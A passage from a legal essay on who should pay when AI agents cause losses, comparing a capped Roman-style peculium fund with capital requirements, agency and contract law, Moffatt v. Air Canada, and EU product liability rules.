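The law could instead require operators to hold capital in proportion to the possible harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because an operator with its own money at stake still has a reason to be careful. However, the requirement excludes people who could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. A small firm would need $10 million in the bank to run the agent that earns $120,000, even though everyone would gain if the firm ran it carefully. Shavell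 therefore concludes that the best requirement is lower than the possible harm.

His requirement only sets a condition of entry, however. An operator with more than the minimum can still lose more, so the argument supports requiring security but not capping liability. The money also has to stay in the fund. An operator could move the agent's earnings out every night, a kind of self-help that the *actio tributoria* partly restrained in Rome, or let a hundred copies of the agent draw on a fund meant for one.

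### Setting the cap aside

Supporters of a cap can also point out that courts already make exceptions to limited liability. A court can "pierce the veil" of a company and make its shareholders pay if they used it for fraud or injustice, and some courts also consider whether they gave it far too little capital. Courts could set aside the cap on an agent's fund in the same way.

This would catch an operator who emptied the fund the day before a lawsuit. But the operator in the example deceived no one and paid in the $1 million that the law required. It is careless because the law made carelessness profitable. A court could still decide that $1 million was too little for a $10 million risk, but if that is the test, the cap would not limit liability when losses exceed the fund, which is the only time a cap matters.

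Piercing is also unpredictable. In 1985 the American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote that, like lightning, it is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Even frequent piercing might not be enough. If courts set the cap aside in half of all cases, the operator's expected liability would rise from $10,000 to $55,000. The operator would still deploy the agent and skip the precaution, even though taking it would now reduce that liability by $27,500.

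### What limited companies already allow

Critics have a harder time answering the reply that an operator can already cap its liability by forming a limited company. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically required no minimum capital to form one, and that Kentucky had dropped its $1,000 requirement. Suppose a company owns only $20,000 and a subscription to an AI agent. Although it is legally liable for the whole $10 million, its victims can collect only $20,000, and its expected liability is $200 a year.

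If the capped fund really held the $1 million, those victims would receive fifty times as much, and the operator would have fifty times as much reason to be careful, though still not enough. This advantage is easy to miss when comparing a capped fund with full liability on paper, without considering what the operator owns.

However, victims gain from the $1 million, not from the cap. A law could require that money and leave the operator liable for the rest. Victims of the penniless company would get the same $1 million, and victims of a rich operator would get all $10 million. The cap is worth adding only if operators would otherwise refuse to deploy useful agents. A cautious small firm that could not get insurance might refuse for fear of ruin, but it can already limit its liability by forming a company.

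A capped fund would also protect operators more than a company does in some ways. A company's creditors can reach everything it owns, including retained profits, whereas the operator decides how much to leave in an agent's fund beyond the legal minimum. People who cause harm through their own negligence generally remain personally liable even if they work for a company. A large firm can already put each risky agent in a separate subsidiary, but a cap that came with every agent would spare it the paperwork. Chesterman accepts the use of corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability is transparent and the usual company rules apply. Supporters who rely on the comparison with companies should accept those conditions too.

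### Contract partners and strangers

The calculations so far assume that the victims had no say in whether they bore the risk. Suppose instead that the $10 million loss would fall on the agent's suppliers, who know the odds and can see that the fund holds $1 million. They have a 1% chance of losing the other $9 million, so they charge an extra $90,000 a year to deal with the agent. The operator also has an expected liability of $10,000, so its total cost is $100,000, the same as under full liability, and it does not deploy the agent. If the agent were useful enough to deploy, the operator would have a reason to prove to its suppliers that it had taken the precaution, because they would then charge less.

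Shavell finds that when the people a firm may harm are its own customers, compulsory capital or insurance tends to do more harm than good, because customers allow for the risk when they decide whether to buy. This depends on what customers know. A wholesaler may check an agent's balance and ask the operator for a guarantee, but a consumer buying a train ticket will not. A supplier's AI agent that accepts orders within a second needs a register it can consult just as fast, like the one Katz and MacDonald proposed.

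Strangers cannot charge extra for a risk they never agreed to. If an agent deletes the records of a hospital that has no dealings with the agent's operator, the hospital will have had no chance to refuse the risk or ask for a guarantee. The hospital could buy its own insurance, as drivers do against uninsured motorists. That would pay for the damage, but the operator's expected liability would still be $10,000, so the operator would still skip the precaution.

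## Whether agency, vicarious and product liability already do the work

A cap can only limit a liability that already exists. The calculations so far assumed that an operator without a cap would owe the whole loss, but that depends on the ordinary law of contracts, negligence and products. If that law already makes the operator pay, a digital peculium can only reduce what the victim recovers. Supporters need to show that a fund would help in cases where the law makes nobody pay.

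### The nearest modern rules

| Roman remedy | Nearest modern rule | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| *Actio institoria* and *actio exercitoria* (appointed manager or shipmaster) | Actual and apparent authority | A modern principal becomes a party to the contract and the agent usually drops out. The Roman master owed the debt alongside the manager. |
| *Quod iussu* (command) | Express authority and ratification | The master could tell the creditor to deal with the slave "at my risk", which today would look like a guarantee. |
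| *De in rem verso* (benefit received) | Unjust enrichment | Modern courts often refuse claims against someone who benefited from another person's contract. The Roman action existed for that very case. |
| *De peculio* | Limited company | A company owns its assets and owes its own debts. The master owned the peculium and deducted what the slave owed him. |
| *Tributoria* (pro rata sharing) | Insolvency law | Insolvency usually reaches all the debtor's assets, and an independent official divides them. The master divided only the trading stock, and did it himself. |
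| Noxal surrender | Liability for employees or animals | An employer cannot hand over the employee instead of paying, and a dog's owner cannot normally hand over the dog. |

Actual authority is the power that a principal has given an agent, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority is the power that outsiders reasonably believe the agent has because of something the principal did. Either kind of authority makes the principal fully liable. If these rules applied to software, an operator who set up an AI agent to buy supplies would have no cap on liability.

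### Contracts made by software

Strictly speaking, agency law does not apply to AI agents, because legal agency is a relationship between two persons who consent to it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, excludes computer programs for this reason. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) quotes its comment that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and notes that the words "at present" imply this could change.

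Suppliers still have more recourse than they had before the praetor intervened. Legislatures took the simpler route of treating whatever the software does as the act of the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, calls such software an "electronic agent", but its drafters explain in their comments that they mean a tool. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms.

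The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL (2024), took the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text for countries to enact. The Model Law expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as today's AI agents can. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution.

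These rules are harder on operators than agency law would be. A principal can sometimes escape a contract by showing that a human agent exceeded his authority, but an operator whose tool goes wrong cannot, because there is no agent. Kolt quotes Chesterman's warning that the agency analogy stops being useful when an AI system goes beyond its user's control.

An agent might order ten thousand units at $5 each when its operator wanted ten, so the operator gets a bill for $50,000 instead of $50. If the supplier had no reason to be suspicious, the operator has to pay. But if the operator is a small café that has ordered ten boxes a month for years, the supplier should probably have noticed the mistake. Contract law often lets a party out of a mistake that the other side knew about. Similarly, under the Model Law, the supplier cannot rely on an action that the operator could not reasonably have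 expected, if the supplier knew or should have known this. Capping liability at a peculium of $1,000 would leave the unsuspecting supplier $49,000 short, and it would not help the café, which already owes nothing for the mistaken order.

The test is harder to apply when the supplier also uses software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led one trader's program to sell at roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority asked what its programmer had known when he wrote the program. This approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. Nobody writes an AI agent's prices in advance, so a court would have to ask what someone other than the programmer knew, presumably the operator. Businesses can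 settle some of this beforehand by contract, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for them in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

Most wrong purchases will be smaller. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite a *Washington Post* columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. They also imagine an assistant whose boss tells him to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. He pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75, and they think he probably had implied authority to do so. Without it, he might have had to bear the cost himself. An AI agent cannot repay its operator, so whether it had authority to buy the eggs makes little practical difference. The grocer keeps the money unless its own policy or consumer law allows a return.

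The operator can try to recover from the developer, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on the limits of agency law, notes that providers often cap their liability in their terms of service. These caps are probably the closest thing to a digital peculium in current use, although they protect the developer instead of the operator and do not bind people who haven't agreed to the terms.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and later rulings

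An operator may also have to pay for what its software tells people. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The answer, quoted by the law firm Lerners, was that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. It linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel, but Moffatt did not read the page. He bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

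Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". It called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt had claimed $880 and won about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada was liable only for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have a better defence to that claim. The decision also does not bind other courts.

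Two later rulings also applied existing law to automated systems. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled against a business information service whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The court rejected the service's defence that the process was fully automated. In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant sue a software vendor as the agent of the employers who used its screening tools. The agent in that case was the vendor, not the software. None of these three disputes involved an AI agent spending its operator's money, so the harder questions about mistakes remain largely untested.

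### Harm to strangers

The hospital whose records a stranger's agent deleted has no contract to sue on. Vicarious liability, which makes even a careful employer pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, is also unlikely to help, because it normally requires a wrong by the employee and software cannot commit one in law. Reviving noxal surrender faces the same problem. Cursi points out in *IA* (2026) that a Roman master answered for a slave's wrong only if the slave had acted with intent or fault.

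Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would hold the person who controls an AI system strictly liable, since the system itself can neither be liable nor pay. An employer can escape liability if the employee was pursuing business of his own, but Lior thinks an AI system has no business of its own, so its principal would be liable for everything it did. She accepts that this is technically primary liability, not vicarious. Her conclusion depends little on the agency analogy, and she says that readers who reject the analogy should still accept strict liability.

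In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner keep the requirement that the agent act wrongfully, but would let software meet it. A court would ask whether the agent's decision fell below the standard for that task. If it did, the operator would be liable even if it was not at fault. For the standard, an expert group advising the European Commission had suggested in 2019 that courts compare the software with a human assistant, or with similar machines once these outperform humans.

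The proposals differ when a careful human would have caused the same harm. Suppose the hospital's own system wrongly confirmed that it had backed up the records, so any careful technician would have deleted them too. Lior would hold the operator liable, but Beckers and Teubner would not. An employer would not be liable for a human technician in that situation either, so Beckers and Teubner's rule neither rewards nor punishes firms for replacing people with software. Lior has a reason to go further, since a duty of care alone may not keep harmful agents out of use.

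Both proposals depend on identifying the operator, which is not always easy. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists four parties that may shape what an agent does: the model's trainer, its host, the business that builds a product around it, and the user. A passenger who asks an airline's own agent for a flight under $300 is a customer, not the principal. Kolt suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to put it right.

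Without such a reform, the hospital can still sue the operator for the operator's own carelessness. US agency law already makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt proposes a comparable rule for AI. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this kind of liability to AI agents that delegate. An operator who carelessly chooses an agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then recruits other agents, they think the operator is more likely to be liable for negligent supervision. In the hospital's case, a court might ask why the agent could delete records at all, and why no one had to approve the deletion.

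The hospital must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that this requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The difficulty is real but easy to exaggerate, because courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. For example, an operator who lets an agent delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones.

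Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute does not make them strictly liable.

### Product liability

The hospital could also bring a claim against the developer. Product liability usually does not require proof of carelessness, but the product must have been defective. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed, but not claims over the ideas it expressed.

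When Heine and Quintavalla wrote, it was unclear whether the EU's 1985 product liability directive covered software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or that the defect caused the damage, courts can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

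The old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million European currency units (the euro's predecessor). Under the new directive, national law cannot limit what a liable company owes the victim, so a peculium that capped a developer's liability under these rules would be unlawful in the EU.

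But the directive would not help the hospital, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that was not used solely for professional purposes, or loss of data that was not used professionally at all. A patient injured because the records were missing might have a claim against the developer. The operator is not normally liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, including against operators, but withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement. Claims against careless operators therefore still depend mainly on national law.

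### How large the gap is

Neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl want courts to simply apply agency law to software. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems and concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including clearer liability. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that agency law may reward operators for *not* controlling their programs, since a principal's liability often depends on control. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and expect software engineers to prevent many of them. For example, an agent cannot buy blueberries unless a shop's systems accept the order, and online shops and card companies have long experience with bad orders.

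That is persuasive for purchases, but a merchant's checks protect only those who deal with the merchant, so they do not protect the hospital. An agent may also use a website by clicking and typing as a person does, so the merchant may not know it is dealing with software.

Heine and Quintavalla see a gap that existing law cannot fully close. An operator that has maintained its system to the current standard may owe a blameless victim nothing. When a bank employee refuses a couple a mortgage partly because software gave them a biased risk score, it may be impossible to separate the employee's contribution from the software's.

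Auer replies that damages are the exception in law. Most losses happen without anyone breaching a duty, and the law deliberately leaves them with whoever suffers them, so an uncompensated loss is not in itself a gap. She is right, and an uncompensated loss alone therefore doesn't justify a new legal status for software. However, legislatures have often decided that victims should not bear a particular risk, as many did with cars. Auer's general principle doesn't determine whether AI agents belong in that group, which depends on how much harm they do and who can reduce it.

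### Cases that remain

A well-designed agent with a careful operator may still delete the hospital's records. If no one was at fault and the agent had no defect, the hospital has no claim to bring against a fund, so a fund alone would not help. But operators could accept strict liability in exchange for a cap. Under German road traffic law, for example, a car's keeper pays for injuries regardless of fault, up to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm, and a victim who proves fault can claim more. Such a rule would let the hospital recover something instead of nothing, as the *actio de peculio* did for Roman suppliers. This is the best argument for capping operators' liability, although the German limit does not depend on what a particular fund contains, and compulsory insurance backs it.

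**Pure economic loss** is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Courts often refuse to compensate it because they fear endless claims. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered for the metal spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not for the profit on four more melts that it had no power to carry out. Moffatt's loss was also purely economic, but he was a customer relying on the company's advice. If an agent overloads a booking site and a hundred hotels lose a day's trade, most of them will probably recover nothing. A fund would help only if legislators also gave the hotels a claim. A cap might then make the claim more acceptable, but the hotels would have to share whatever the fund held.

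In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy masses of protected material. They argue that the user's request was too general to make him liable and that the agents' autonomy shields everyone else. But their remedy suggests that the liability gap is smaller than they claim. They would use the agents' goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of the human choices behind them, which assumes that someone has often made a blameworthy choice.

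Sometimes nobody will be able to tell which AI agent caused a loss. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held two hunters liable when both had fired carelessly and nobody could tell whose shot had hit the victim. That rule would not help the victim if neither agent's operator was careless. Giving each agent its own fund would not help either, because the victim would not know which fund to claim from. A common pool, which Beckers and Teubner propose for such cases, could pay even if the agent was never identified, but it would be closer to an industry compensation scheme than to a peculium.

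When no operator can be identified, a fund could pay the victim if someone had set it up and an independent custodian held the money. But people who abandon an agent, or hide behind one, are the least likely to have set one up. Britain has the same problem with uninsured and untraced drivers, and motor insurers there jointly finance a body that pays those drivers' victims. Developers and hosting companies could finance a similar body.

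Cursi looks outside slavery for the origins of liability for other people's acts, and one of her examples fits this case better than the peculium does. If something thrown from a Roman apartment hit a passer-by, the victim could sue the occupant without proving who had thrown it. A modern legislature could likewise make a hosting company liable for an agent running on its servers until the company named the customer responsible. That rule would not cover an agent running on its absent owner's computer, so a compensation scheme would still be needed there.
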